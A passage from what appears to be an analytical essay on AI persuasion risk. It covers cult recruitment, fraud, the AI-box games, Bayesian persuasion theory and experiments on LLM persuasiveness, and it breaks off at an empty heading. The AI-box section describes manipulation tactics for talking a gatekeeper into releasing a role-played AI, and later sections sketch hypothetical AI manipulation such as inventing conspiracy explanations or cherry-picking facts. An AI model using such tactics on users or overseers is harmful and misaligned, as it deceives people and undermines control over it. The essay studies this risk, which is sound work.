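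It took more than a single conversation to turn Amy into a hijacker. The group separated members who became close friends, sometimes by sending them to different parts of the world. When she expressed doubts, her superiors told her to stop intellectualising. She fasted regularly and slept little. Later she went to a training centre in a remote part of South America, where she was sexually abused and lived in constant fear of punishment. Her trainer there encouraged another young woman to kill herself as a revolutionary gesture, and wrote the leaflets for it.

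Barker relates Amy's isolation to Solomon Asch's experiments from the 1950s, in which everyone else in a room gave the same wrong answer about which of several lines was longest. Many people went along with it, but they were much more likely to answer correctly if even one other person did. Because Amy no longer heard from her family and old friends, her leaders did not need better arguments than theirs.

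### Charismatic leaders

A leader's influence seems to depend on circumstances as well as personal gifts. Adolf Hitler is the usual example of a gifted persuader, and his party's share of the vote rose from 2.6% in 1928 to 37.3% in July 1932. He can hardly have become fourteen times as persuasive in four years, but the Depression had put millions of Germans out of work. The Depression doesn't fully explain the rise, since the Communists campaigned in the same crisis and rose only from about 11% to 14%.

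Peter Selb and Simon Munzert's *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects* (2018) compared places where Hitler spoke with similar places where he did not, and found almost no difference in how the Nazi vote changed. The exception was the 1932 presidential run-off, which followed a very short and one-sided campaign. His speeches may still have inspired party activists or reached voters through the newspapers, but this comparison would not detect either effect.

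Grigori Rasputin's influence over the Russian imperial family depended even more on circumstances. The empress believed that he could heal her son, who had haemophilia. Many courtiers who met him were unimpressed, and a group of nobles murdered him in 1916.

Followers also do much of the persuading themselves. Barker uses the word "charismatization" for the way members of a movement build up a picture of their leader and so give him authority over their lives. Amy, a member of one such movement, had not heard of its guru when she joined. She learned about him from pictures and older members' stories, came to feel that she had a personal relationship with him, and believed that he spoke to her in dreams. He almost certainly did not know that she existed, and when she first saw him in person, she was struck by how ugly he was.

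There may also have been many speakers as gifted as Hitler who are forgotten because circumstances never favoured them. If so, the gift is more common and less powerful than it looks. An AI as eloquent as the most charismatic people in history would therefore not necessarily have their influence, because it would also need an audience that wanted what it offered. It might find one among people who already confide in it, since they could idealise a chatbot as readily as Amy idealised a man she had never spoken to.

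### Romance and investment fraud

Fraudsters regularly ruin people without guards or training centres. Many never meet their victims, but their messages can evidently persuade people to hand over their life savings. In 2024 the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received about 48,000 complaints of investment fraud, with losses of about $6.6 billion, and about 18,000 complaints of romance and similar confidence fraud, with losses of about $670 million. The average loss per complaint was about $137,000 for investment fraud and $37,000 for confidence fraud.

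Fraudsters succeed mainly by getting victims to believe things that are false. The victim of a romance fraud thinks that the other person exists and loves them, and the victim of an investment fraud sees profits growing on a website that the fraudster controls. If those beliefs were true, sending the money could be sensible. When FBI agents contacted people they had identified as victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, about three-quarters did not know they were being defrauded. The others would be harder for the sceptics to explain if some of them kept paying after they had realised, but the figure does not show how many did.

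Fraudsters also fail with nearly everyone. The 48,000 complaints amount to about one for every 7,000 Americans. Many victims never report their losses, but even if only one in ten did, the rate would be one person in 700 over a year in which most adults received fraudulent messages. The few who respond have in effect volunteered for weeks or months of conversation.

### The AI-box games

A series of informal experiments removed most of these advantages. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for decades that advanced AI could destroy humanity, was debating people who thought a dangerous AI would be safe if it could communicate only through a text terminal. They could not imagine anything it might say that would make them let it out. He offered to play the AI in a private text chat lasting at least two hours, and to pay the other player, the gatekeeper, a small sum if they had not agreed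 to release him by the end.

The rules Yudkowsky published after the first two games allow the AI player to lie and manipulate, but not to offer or threaten anything in the real world. The gatekeeper has to release the AI knowingly, so tricking them into typing the words by accident does not count. The gatekeeper may resist however they like, including by being illogical or dropping out of character, as long as they keep talking. The gatekeeper therefore knows exactly what the other player wants, like the well-informed person in the claim.

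Yudkowsky won both games in 2002, with $10 and $20 at stake. According to his essay *Shut up and do the impossible!*, people then offered him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He played three more games, won the first and lost the other two, and then stopped because he disliked the person he became when he was losing. Justin Corwin played 26 games as the AI and, according to the forum LessWrong, won many but not all of them. Corwin approached his gatekeepers, whereas Yudkowsky's came to him.

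A player called Tuxedage gives the fullest account of how the games work, although he too keeps the transcripts secret. His record as the AI was two wins and three losses. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, he recommends writing a script in advance, keeping up a pace that gives the gatekeeper no time to think, and looking for whatever moves that particular person emotionally. He also says that the gatekeeper should win by default. He reports that he put his chances at 90% and 85% before two later games and lost both. One of those gatekeepers won partly because they had read his earlier advice and guessed what he would do.

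SoundLogic, the gatekeeper who lost to Tuxedage, said after much thought that he no longer stood by the decision. He described it as a phase that had lasted quite a while rather than a momentary lapse. According to the claim, this is very difficult to produce in a forewarned person.

However, he had little to lose. Every gatekeeper knew that no AI would escape, so letting it out meant losing a game and perhaps some money. Higher stakes may have made gatekeepers harder to persuade. Yudkowsky won both games worth $20 or less, but he and Tuxedage won only one of five in which hundreds or thousands of dollars were at stake. Seven games are far too few to establish a trend, and the later gatekeepers may also have been better prepared. In the comments on a more recent game, one reader offered to bet up to $100,000 at ten-to-one odds that no human could get them to release the AI, and predicted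 that nobody would accept.

The wins are hard to interpret because the transcripts are secret. Yudkowsky withheld his because he thought anyone who read one would say that those particular arguments would not have worked on them, and would learn nothing about the arguments that might. But without transcripts, outsiders cannot tell whether a gatekeeper gave in for a reason that would apply only in a game, such as wanting people to take AI risk more seriously. In some of Tuxedage's games, a third person read the logs and confirmed that the players had followed the rules, which makes fakery less likely but does not tell outsiders why the gatekeepers gave in.

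Yudkowsky also played only with people who were already interested in the dangers of advanced AI, who may take elaborate hypothetical arguments more seriously than a prison guard would. Nobody knows how many uneventful gatekeeper wins went unreported. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

AI box games are most useful as a warning against overconfidence in one's own resistance to persuasion. Datawitch, in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, played against a housemate, certain that losing was impossible, and gave in after about four exhausting hours. One gatekeeper who beat Tuxedage had thought the same beforehand but came close to losing. He concluded that he had been terribly wrong to judge how persuadable he was by whether he could think of an argument that would persuade him.

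## What theory predicts when the listener knows the persuader's aims

The gatekeepers in the AI-box games knew what the other player wanted, and some of them gave in anyway. Economists have studied an ideal listener who should be harder to persuade. She assigns probabilities to everything relevant to her decision, updates them by the rules of probability when she hears something new, and then takes the action that looks best. She also knows what the persuader wants and how he chooses what to tell her. If no amount of capability can persuade her to harm herself, her persuasion threshold is infinite, and the sceptics' claim depends on how closely real people resemble her.

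Nobody can manipulate an ideal listener, because her reasoning never fails. A persuader could still try to mislead her by controlling what she learns.

### The value of information

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman is deciding whether to put her savings into an investment scheme. If it is sound, she will gain £10,000, and if it is a fraud, she will lose £90,000. Let μ be the probability she gives to its being sound. Investing is then worth 10μ − 90(1 − μ) thousand pounds on average. Staying out is worth nothing, so the most she can expect, in thousands of pounds, is

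V(μ) = max(0, 100μ − 90)

She should invest only if μ is above 90%. On a graph, V is flat up to that point and then rises in a straight line. This shape is convex, meaning that a straight line joining any two of its points never passes below it. V is convex for every decision, because the expected payoff of each action changes in a straight line as the probability changes, and the highest of several straight lines is always convex.

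The beliefs she might hold after a message must also average to the belief she held before it. If she expected the salesman to leave her more confident on average, she should already be more confident. Suppose she is 60% confident, and his presentation is equally likely to move her to 95% or 25%. She would stay out at 60% or 25%, but at 95% investing is worth £5,000 to her. Hearing him is therefore worth £2,500 to her on average, even if he only wants her money.

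Convexity and the averaging rule together give a general result. If μ₀ is her belief before a message, μ₁ is her belief after it and E means the average, then

E[V(μ₁)] ≥ V(E[μ₁]) = V(μ₀)

The inequality follows from convexity and the equality from the averaging rule. An ideal listener therefore cannot expect to lose by listening, whoever is talking. Intuitively, she can always ignore the message and do what she would have done without it.

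The result holds only on average. When she is 95% confident, she invests, and one time in twenty she loses £90,000. The result also requires that she understand how the salesman chooses his messages and that the messages change only her beliefs. A persuader who wears someone down for four hours, as happened in one of the AI-box games, changes more than their beliefs.

### The prosecutor and the judge

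Persuasion can still change what an ideal listener does. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants to convict every defendant and a judge who wants to reach the right verdict. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides which tests to run and which witnesses to call, but he must by law report everything he finds.

Without evidence, the judge acquits everyone, since each defendant is probably innocent. If the investigation were perfectly accurate, she would convict the 30% who are guilty. The prosecutor gets more convictions with an investigation that incriminates all the guilty and three in seven of the innocent. The results for 100 defendants are as follows.

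| | Report incriminates, judge convicts | Report clears, judge acquits |
|---|---|---|
| 30 guilty defendants | 30 | 0 |
| 70 innocent defendants | 30 | 40 |

Exactly half of the defendants whom the investigation incriminates are guilty. The judge is therefore indifferent between the two verdicts, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she convicts when indifferent. She convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

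She is right in 70 cases out of 100, convicting all 30 guilty people and acquitting 40 of the 70 innocent ones. She would also have been right in 70 if she had seen no evidence and acquitted everyone. The prosecutor has changed her verdict in most cases without making her worse off on average. This is true even though 30 innocent people go to prison, because wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals lower her payoff equally.

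The averaging rule also limits how often any persuader can succeed. If a listener acts only when her belief reaches some level t, the chance that it does is at most μ₀/t, because otherwise her later beliefs would average more than μ₀. The judge convicts at 0.5, so the limit is 0.3/0.5, or 60%, and the prosecutor reaches it. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that their sender gains at least as much as a sender in any other communication game, so senders who can lie or hide results face the same limit.

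For a self-harmful act, the listener's starting belief that the act is best for her is much lower. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that giving away her house is best for her, and would do it if she thought the chance was 50%. No persuader, however capable, then has more than a 2 in 10,000 chance of success. In the notation used earlier, θ is infinite for every p above 0.0002. Someone who is already torn is much more exposed. If she starts at 30%, a persuader's chance of success can be as high as 60%.

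The prosecutor's success is also fragile, because he leaves the judge exactly indifferent, so even a little more evidence of her own would improve her verdicts. Kamenica and Gentzkow find a similar pattern in sales. A car dealer may do best by telling some customers that a car is wrong for them, because the others then trust him just enough to buy. Listening to him leaves the customers no worse off, though all the gains go to the dealer.

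### Cheap talk

The prosecutor benefits from the law that makes him report his findings, because it gives the judge a reason to believe him. Most persuaders can say anything without penalty, which economists call cheap talk. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses a sender who knows some quantity and a receiver who has to act on it. It shows that in equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing strategy alone, the sender reveals only which of several ranges the quantity lies in.

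Suppose a financial adviser knows what share of a client's savings should go into the stock market, while the client knows only that every share from 0 to 1 is equally likely to be right. She wants to invest the right share, but he earns commission and wants her to invest b more. Each person's loss is the square of the difference between the share she invests and the share that person wants. If she took his figures literally, he would add b to each one. She would expect this and subtract b, he would add more, and exact figures would soon mean nothing.

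Vague statements can remain credible because the adviser can exaggerate only by a large amount. If b is 0.1, he can credibly say either "below 30%" or "above 30%", and the client then invests the midpoint of that range, 15% or 65%. When the right share is exactly 30%, he wants her to invest 40%, which is 25 points from either result, so he is equally happy with either statement. He prefers the lower result when the right share is below 30% and the higher one when it is above 30%, so he has no reason to lie.

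Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, gives the general condition. The adviser must be indifferent at every boundary between two ranges. If θₙ is the position of the nth boundary, this requires

θₙ₊₁ = 2θₙ − θₙ₋₁ + 4b

Each range must therefore be wider than the one below it by 4b. If there are N ranges and the lowest has width w, the widths add up to Nw + 2N(N − 1)b, which must equal 1. Since w has to be greater than zero,

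2N(N − 1)b < 1

The number of distinguishable messages falls quickly as interests diverge.

| Adviser's bias b | Most messages the client can tell apart |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 |
| 0.05 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 2 |
| 0.25 or more | 1, so she learns nothing |

The formula does not include the adviser's intelligence, so two advisers who both know the right answer and have the same bias face the same limit, even if one is much more intelligent.

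A manipulator who wants one particular act, whatever the facts, is in an even worse position. He would send whichever message worked best whether or not the act was good for the listener, so she would learn nothing from it. Wolitzky gives the case of a sender who always wants the same one of two actions as an example where every equilibrium is uninformative.

Longer conversations help only to a limited extent. In *Straight Talk*, Chen, Goltsman and colleagues (2017) study the same setting with several rounds of talk, where a lottery that neither side can rig decides whether the conversation continues. With two rounds, informative talk is possible up to a bias of 1/√8, or about 0.35, instead of 0.25. Further rounds convey more within that range but do not extend it, at least for the type of conversation they examine. At a bias of one half or more, even a mediator who passes messages between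 the two sides cannot make talk informative.

In this setting, a longer conversation benefits the adviser only if it also benefits the client, because their average payoffs always differ by the same amount, b². This is unlike a cult slowly wearing down a recruit, where the cult gains while harming the recruit.

Cheap talk can also work when the persuader is indifferent about part of the decision. In one of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two products and a customer who will buy at most one. He cares only about making a sale, so he can honestly tell her which product suits her better. That raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds, and both of them benefit. Wolitzky doubts that such results are robust, because a seller who slightly preferred selling one product might always recommend that one. Still, a manipulator could be truthful about everything except the one act it cares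 about, and a listener who did not know which act that was would have good reason to rely on what the manipulator said.

### Discounting a capable persuader

The same reasoning applies to a single very good argument. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI urges a woman to sign her house over to a stranger. She starts with odds of 1 to 9,999 that doing so is best for her. The AI then makes an excellent case in which she cannot find a flaw. She thinks a manipulator this able could make an equally good case one time in five even if the act would ruin her.

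The chance of her hearing such a case is at most 1 if the act really is best for her, and one in five if it is not. The case is therefore at most five times as likely in the first situation as in the second, a figure called the likelihood ratio. Multiplying her starting odds by 5 gives odds of 5 to 9,999, or a probability of about 0.05%, so she should refuse even though she has no answer to the argument.

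If she thinks the AI is more capable, so that it could make an equally good case for anything, the likelihood ratio falls to 1 and her belief does not change.

| Chance that the persuader could make an equally good case for a harmful act | Largest likelihood ratio | Her belief afterwards, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 1.0% |
| 1 in 5 | 5 | 0.05% |
| Certain | 1 | 0.01% |

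Extra capability reduces the AI's influence over this listener once she knows about it. This protects her, but it also means that a highly capable AI could not convince her by argument to give up the house even if that really were best for her, perhaps because the house was about to collapse and she would be liable for the damage. The AI would have to point her to evidence she could check herself.

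Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022) found a related effect in a model where a sender commissions a study and can influence the report with some probability. Raising that probability can help the receiver and can make the sender's payoff drop suddenly. In the courtroom example, suppose the prosecutor can secretly rewrite some fraction of the reports so that they incriminate the defendant. Up to three in seven, he can compensate by running a more accurate investigation and still convict 60% of defendants. Above that, more than half of the incriminated defendants will be innocent even if the investigation itself is perfect. The judge then stops convicting anyone, and the prosecutor's success rate falls from 60% to zero.

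### Hidden aims and selected facts

The woman in the illustration knew she was dealing with a manipulator. A well-informed person, as defined earlier, knows only that the AI's aims may conflict with hers, and how far her belief can rise depends on how likely she thinks that is. Suppose she gives it one chance in 100 and believes that an honest AI would never make a strong case for an act that would ruin her. If the act is harmful, the chance of hearing a strong case for it is then one in 100 times one in five, or one in 500. Her belief can rise to about 4.8% instead of 0.05%. If she puts the chance of conflicting aims at one in 10,000, it can rise to about 83%.

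Her protection therefore comes mostly from suspicion, which a year of honest help would reduce. She regains some protection if she allows for honest mistakes. If an honest AI would wrongly make such a case one time in 1,000, her belief cannot rise above about 9%, however much she trusts its motives. People who trust an adviser's motives may forget to allow for mistakes.

Facts that the listener can check are harder to discount than arguments, but a persuader can choose which facts to show. Suppose a trader shows a client ten real trades, all profitable. If a skilled trader makes money on 90% of trades and an unskilled one on 50%, ten wins in a row are about 360 times as likely from the skilled trader. But if he picked them from 1,000 trades, she learns nothing about his skill from them, because either kind of trader could have shown her ten wins.

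An ideal listener who knew what evidence a persuader had would assume that whatever he left out hurt his case. When a car seller does not mention the mileage, for example, buyers assume it is high, so sellers with low mileage have a reason to mention it. Buyers then think even worse of the sellers who stay silent. This reasoning only works if the listener knows what the persuader could have shown her. If an AI can search millions of true statements for the few that support its case, she has no good idea how much it left out.

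Few people reason like the ideal listener, even when they have the information they need. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that if persuasion systematically harms its audience, limited rationality may be the reason. In one of their examples, a lobbyist can fund a study to influence a politician. In their model, he commissions either a fully revealing study or none, depending on how far his interests diverge from the public's. Yet industry-funded studies often seem to favour the industry. Their possible explanations include that the intended audience is not fully rational and that lobbyists can distort the results afterwards.

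A LessWrong discussion with the same title, *Bayesian persuasion*, applies the model to persuasive AI and adds a more basic difficulty. An ideal listener needs a list of all the ways the world might be, which is practically impossible to make in most cases, and a frightened person with an hour to decide will fall far short of it. A later section covers experiments on how much knowledge and warnings protect real people.

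### Persuaders who supply interpretations

A persuader can also change a listener's beliefs without giving her new facts. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2021) studies persuaders who offer explanations for events the listener already knows about. In the paper's framework, she finds an explanation more compelling when it makes those events more likely, given her prior beliefs.

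Suppose, again with invented numbers, that in one month a woman loses her job, her sister stops calling and her bank freezes her card. She blames bad luck, which would produce such a month about one time in 1,000. An AI suggests that people close to her are plotting to take her savings and that she should move the money somewhere they cannot reach. She had previously put the chance of such a plot at 1 in 10,000, but it would explain all three events.

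How far the AI can move her follows from the rules of probability. Let D be the chance of the events under her own explanation and F their overall chance under the one the AI proposes. Let π be their chance under the AI's explanation if the plot is real. If she accepts that explanation, her belief in the plot becomes

μ₁ = μ₀ × π/F

Since π is a probability, it cannot exceed 1. F has to be at least as large as D, or she would keep her own explanation. Therefore

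μ₁ ≤ μ₀/D

In the example, the limit is one in 10,000 divided by one in 1,000, or 10%. If the events had a one-in-two chance of happening under her own explanation, the limit would be only 0.02%. If they were as unlikely under that explanation as the plot itself, there would be no limit, and she could become certain.

This bound offers little protection because almost any detailed description of a person's life is improbable. Any particular sequence of twenty coin tosses, for example, has a chance of less than one in a million. An AI that had read a year of someone's email could pick out the coincidences that their own view of the world explained worst. In an earlier version of their paper, Schwartzstein and Sunderam found that persuasion misleads people most when there is a lot of data that is partly random and open to interpretation.

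The persuader faces a trade-off, because an explanation that fits the events better changes the listener's mind less. If the AI's account made the events certain whether or not there was a plot, the events would be no evidence of a plot. The AI's best choice is an account that fits only slightly better than the listener's own and attributes as much as possible to the plot.

Telling the listener the truth may not help. If the month really was bad luck, the true explanation fits the events poorly, and Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that people who have heard the true explanation can be most misled when it fits poorly. A rival persuader could return her to her earlier beliefs by offering an even better-fitting explanation that makes the events seem unsurprising. But rivals would have the same effect if the events were real evidence of a plot. The framework also favours a persuader who can tailor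 private messages to each listener, as a chatbot can.

The guarantee that information never hurts on average does not hold here. In their *Online Appendix*, Schwartzstein and Sunderam split the effect on the listener into two parts. The first is the effect of replacing her own explanation with the true one, which helps her on average. The second is the effect of replacing the true explanation with the persuader's, which cannot help her on average, because no explanation leads to better decisions than the true one. If the harm from the second exceeds the gain from the first, she is worse off for having listened.

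An ideal listener would avoid this by recognizing that a clever persuader could nearly always invent such a story about a month of ordinary bad luck, so hearing one should not persuade her. Many people recognize this about horoscopes, but they may not think of it when a chatbot seems to understand their life.

### How hard it is to find a persuasive message

Sceptics could also argue that the right words are hard to find, even if they exist. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (Wojtowicz, 2024) treats persuasion as a computational problem. The listener assigns a probability to each possible state of the world, and each fact she learns rules out some of those states. The persuader looks for a set of true facts that raises her belief in some claim to a chosen level.

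The search is difficult because facts interact, so a persuader who tests them one at a time can discard facts that would persuade the listener together. Suppose the listener considers 100 equally likely possibilities, and the claim is true in 40 of them. Fact A rules out 20 of those 40, along with 25 possibilities in which the claim is false. Fact B rules out the same 20 and a different 25 in which the claim is false. Either fact alone lowers her belief in the claim from 40% to about 36%. Together they leave 30 possibilities, and the claim is true in 20 of them, so her belief rises to about 67%.

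With 30 facts there are about a billion possible selections, and each additional fact doubles the number. Wojtowicz concluded that the problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check. No known method solves every large case of an NP-hard problem in a reasonable time. But adopting the message is easy, because the listener only has to work out her new probability from the facts she hears. Wojtowicz thinks this asymmetry helps explain why people are open to persuasion even when all the relevant information is public, and why work such as litigation has needed so much skilled labour.

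According to Grastien (2025), in *Complexity Results of Persuasion*, the mistake in the original proof was to confuse a group of sets that have no element common to all of them with a group in which no two sets share an element. The proof also required the persuader to make the listener completely certain. That version of the problem is easy because true facts can only rule out possibilities, so the persuader can reveal all of them, and if that does not prove the claim, no selection of them will.

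Grastien gives a new proof for the general case, where the listener need not become certain. It shows that a fast method for persuasion would also solve exact cover, a problem known to be NP-hard, which involves choosing sets from a collection so that every element appears in exactly one chosen set. Each fact stands for a set and rules out some possibilities that count against the claim and some that count in its favour. Grastien chose the probabilities so that the listener reaches the required level of confidence only if the selected facts rule out, without overlap, every unfavourable possibility that the available facts could rule out.

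The corrected result is sound, but it is weak evidence that persuasion takes disproportionate capability. In the hard cases that Grastien constructed, revealing every fact brings the listener to 50%. If there are ten elements to cover, the best selection of facts brings her to less than 51.2%. The difficult search therefore adds only a percentage point or so, which would rarely matter to a real persuader.

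NP-hardness also concerns the worst cases, and a short conversation leaves fewer options to search. If a persuader has 100 facts but time to mention only five, there are about 75 million selections, which a computer could check quickly. Delivery companies plan good routes every day, although finding the shortest one is NP-hard. Finding a protein's lowest-energy shape is also NP-hard in simplified models, yet AlphaFold learned to predict the shapes of real proteins very well. The sceptic's argument requires persuasion to be harder than such tasks, and NP-hardness does not show that it is.

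Other results in this field have similar limits. *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion* (2015) proves that calculating the best payoff a sender like the prosecutor can expect is at least as hard as counting the solutions to an NP problem. The result holds when the listener chooses among several independent actions with different payoff distributions. The calculation is easier when the distributions are identical. A persuader may also do well without finding the best strategy.

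Listeners face hard calculations too. In a problem called constrained delegation, the listener decides in advance which evidence will convince her. *Algorithmic Persuasion with Evidence* (2020) shows that a trivial method gets within a factor of two of the best rule, but that doing even slightly better is computationally hard. If computing power limits both sides, a society-level system has far more of it than the person it is talking to.

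Wojtowicz's version of the problem also gives the persuader the listener's exact probabilities, while a real AI would have to infer them from what she writes and how she reacts. This difficulty would favour the sceptics, because faster searching would not help the AI much if it were wrong about what she already believed.

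## How persuasiveness rises with model size and training

To study how persuasion changes as AI models grow, researchers have had people read messages from models of very different sizes or talk with the models. They usually measure agreement with a political statement on a scale from 0 to 100. An effect of 10 points means that people ended up, on average, 10 points closer to the AI's side than a control group that nobody tried to persuade.

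Participants in these experiments were not asked to do anything harmful, so the results cannot show how capable an AI must be to persuade people to harm themselves. But they are the best evidence on how much persuasiveness increases with capability, which the argument from society's intelligence depends on.

### Written messages

In spring 2024, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested the persuasiveness of 24 language models on 25,982 American adults (*Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion*, 2024). Each model wrote three messages of about 200 words on each of ten policy issues, such as whether to abolish the electoral college. The smallest model had 70 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The largest were GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, whose sizes are not public. The researchers gave the other 22 models the same brief post-training so that differences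 between them would come mostly from size.

A message from a model of average size moved readers by 5.8 points. The effect rose by about 2.9 points for every tenfold increase in a model's parameters (1.26 points per unit of the natural logarithm). Going from 7 billion parameters to 70 billion therefore adds as much as going from 70 billion to 700 billion, although the second step adds ten times as many parameters. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus were not significantly more persuasive than one model with only 7 billion parameters.

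The researchers then looked for what the larger models did better. Length, readability and the amount of moral or emotional language did not predict how persuasive a model was. The only reliable predictor was a score for basic competence, which gave one mark each for writing legibly, staying on topic and arguing for the correct side. Models that averaged two marks or fewer had no effect on readers. After the researchers adjusted for this score, size no longer made a significant difference to persuasiveness.

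The two largest models already had full marks, so Hackenburg and colleagues expected the persuasiveness of single messages to stop rising soon. They were cautious about this explanation because they had not randomly assigned size or competence, so something else could have caused the pattern. They also had not trained any model to persuade, and readers could not reply to the messages.

### Conversations

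The same lead researchers later ran a much larger study of conversations. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) tested 19 models that argued for 707 positions on political issues. Across three experiments, 42,357 UK adults took part, some more than once, for a total of 76,977 participations. They could stop after two exchanges and keep their fee, but the average conversation lasted nine minutes.

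Conversation was clearly more persuasive than a written message. A 200-word message from GPT-4.5 moved people by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them by 3.6 points more. The ceiling predicted by the 2024 study therefore applies at most to single written messages. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained.

The researchers gave a range of open models the same post-training in ordinary conversation to isolate the effect of size. They also tested commercial models, whose developers had post-trained them in different and mostly secret ways. The table shows some of the results. The researchers post-trained the first five models, and the compute figures for the last four are outside estimates.

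| Model | Training compute (smallest model = 1) | Average shift in points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 1 | 1.24 |
| Qwen1.5, 7 billion | 23 | 5.44 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 100 | 5.24 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 880 | 7.95 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 5,100 | 8.70 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 5,300 | 8.62 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 5,300 | 11.76 |
| GPT-4.5 | 29,000 | 10.51 |
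| Grok-3 | 64,000 | 9.05 |

Each tenfold increase in training compute added 1.59 points across all the models (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13) and 1.83 points among the models the researchers post-trained themselves.

Among the developer-trained models, the estimated slope was 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85, so it was not reliably different from zero. The interval also includes 1.59, so size may still matter for commercial models, but the result shows that other differences between them can hide its effect. In one experiment, GPT-3.5 and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o both moved people by 8.45 points, although GPT-4o probably took about 15 times as much compute to train.

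The clearest such difference is between the two versions of GPT-4o. They appear to have used the same amount of initial training and to differ only in post-training, yet the newer one was 3.50 points more persuasive in a direct comparison. According to the fitted line, a hundredfold increase in compute would add only 3.19 points.

The gains from added compute may also be shrinking faster than the straight line predicts. Among the models with identical post-training, going from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters took 23 times the compute and added 4.2 points, while going from 7 to 405 billion took a further 217 times the compute and added only 3.3 points. A flexible curve predicted these models' results slightly better than a straight line, but not by enough for Hackenburg and colleagues to prefer it.

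Other evidence on size is weaker. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no significant difference in persuasiveness between the GPT-3, GPT-4 and Claude 3 families, but it included only three to five studies of each. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) found that larger models persuaded better in simulated games, where the listener was a small language model rather than a person.

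### Training a model to persuade

As far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, the company did not design the newer GPT-4o to win political arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues also tried two post-training methods that explicitly aimed to make models more persuasive.

The simpler method trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. It added only 0.26 points, which could easily be due to chance.

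The more successful method used a reward model, a second AI model that scores the persuading model's replies. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict, from the conversation so far, how far the person's opinion would move by the end. The persuading model then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and the person saw only the highest-scoring one. This added 2.32 points for the two open models tested, which had 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. The smaller model rose from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which took about 50 times as much compute to train.

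The researchers concluded that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems. However, the small model reached 9 points with a version of GPT-4o choosing its replies. A weak model can therefore match a strong one when a strong model selects its replies, but someone without access to a strong model would need to find out whether a small judge works as well.

For commercial models, the reward model added only 0.63 points on average, possibly because their drafts were more alike and left less to choose from. The method could probably do better, because it only compared drafts that followed the same rhetorical strategy. It also optimized only for the next reply, whereas a patient manipulator might accept a worse reply now to gain more trust later.

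Another way to train for persuasion is to use explanations of why one tweet was more persuasive than another. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports that Singh and colleagues trained a small model this way, and it surpassed larger ones such as GPT-4.

Two systems with similar general capability can differ in persuasiveness by more than the gain expected from a hundredfold increase in compute, which complicates the idea of a capability threshold for persuasion. A developer who wanted a manipulative model would not have to wait until ordinary models reached that threshold.

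### Personal information

People who doubt that persuasive skill has a low ceiling point out that an AI system in a private conversation can use everything it knows about the listener. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by giving some models personal information before the conversation began. In the simplest version, the model received the person's initial opinion and their written reasons for it. In other versions, the researchers trained the persuading model or the reward model on this information and nine further items, including age, gender, political party and trust in AI.

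Personalisation added 0.43 points on average (interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no version added more than 1 point. This is small next to the 8.5 points the models achieved without it, which suggests that arguments that persuade one person mostly persuade others too, at least on political opinions.

Earlier findings were mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, describes live debates in which GPT-4 was about as persuasive as a human opponent, but significantly more persuasive when it had a little personal information. It also describes an experiment in which political messages tailored to the reader were no more persuasive than good generic ones.

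The small effect is evidence against the fear that a few facts about someone are enough to control them. It is weaker evidence about an assistant that has read a year of someone's email, because nine facts from a survey reveal little about a person's fears or loyalties, and the model had only nine minutes to use them. Participants in the comparison group also revealed something about themselves to the model through their replies.

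### More claims, more of them false

The most effective strategy was to give people a lot of information. Telling the model to use facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be persuasive. Telling it to appeal to people's moral values, or to draw out their views before arguing, was less effective than simply telling it to be persuasive. A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and Hewitt, 2026), also attributed AI's advantage to how quickly it supplies information.

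Much of the information was wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI system with web search to check 466,769 claims, after confirming that its ratings largely agreed with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not. But accuracy usually fell where persuasion rose:

| Change | Persuasion | Share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Newer GPT-4o instead of older | +3.50 points | −12.5 points |
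| Reward model, on open models | +2.32 points | −2.2 points |
| Imitating persuasive conversations, on open models | +0.26 points | +4.9 points |

With the instruction to use facts, only 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

The falsehoods were probably a side effect of making more claims rather than the reason people changed their minds. When the researchers told a model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

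This mechanism matters for the sceptics' claim. If AI persuades mainly by telling people things they had not heard, it has less to offer a well-informed person, and some of what it says would make that person suspicious. The measured effects come from issues on which most participants had no special knowledge and nothing personal to lose, so they probably overstate how much the same models could persuade someone well-informed.

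### Newer models

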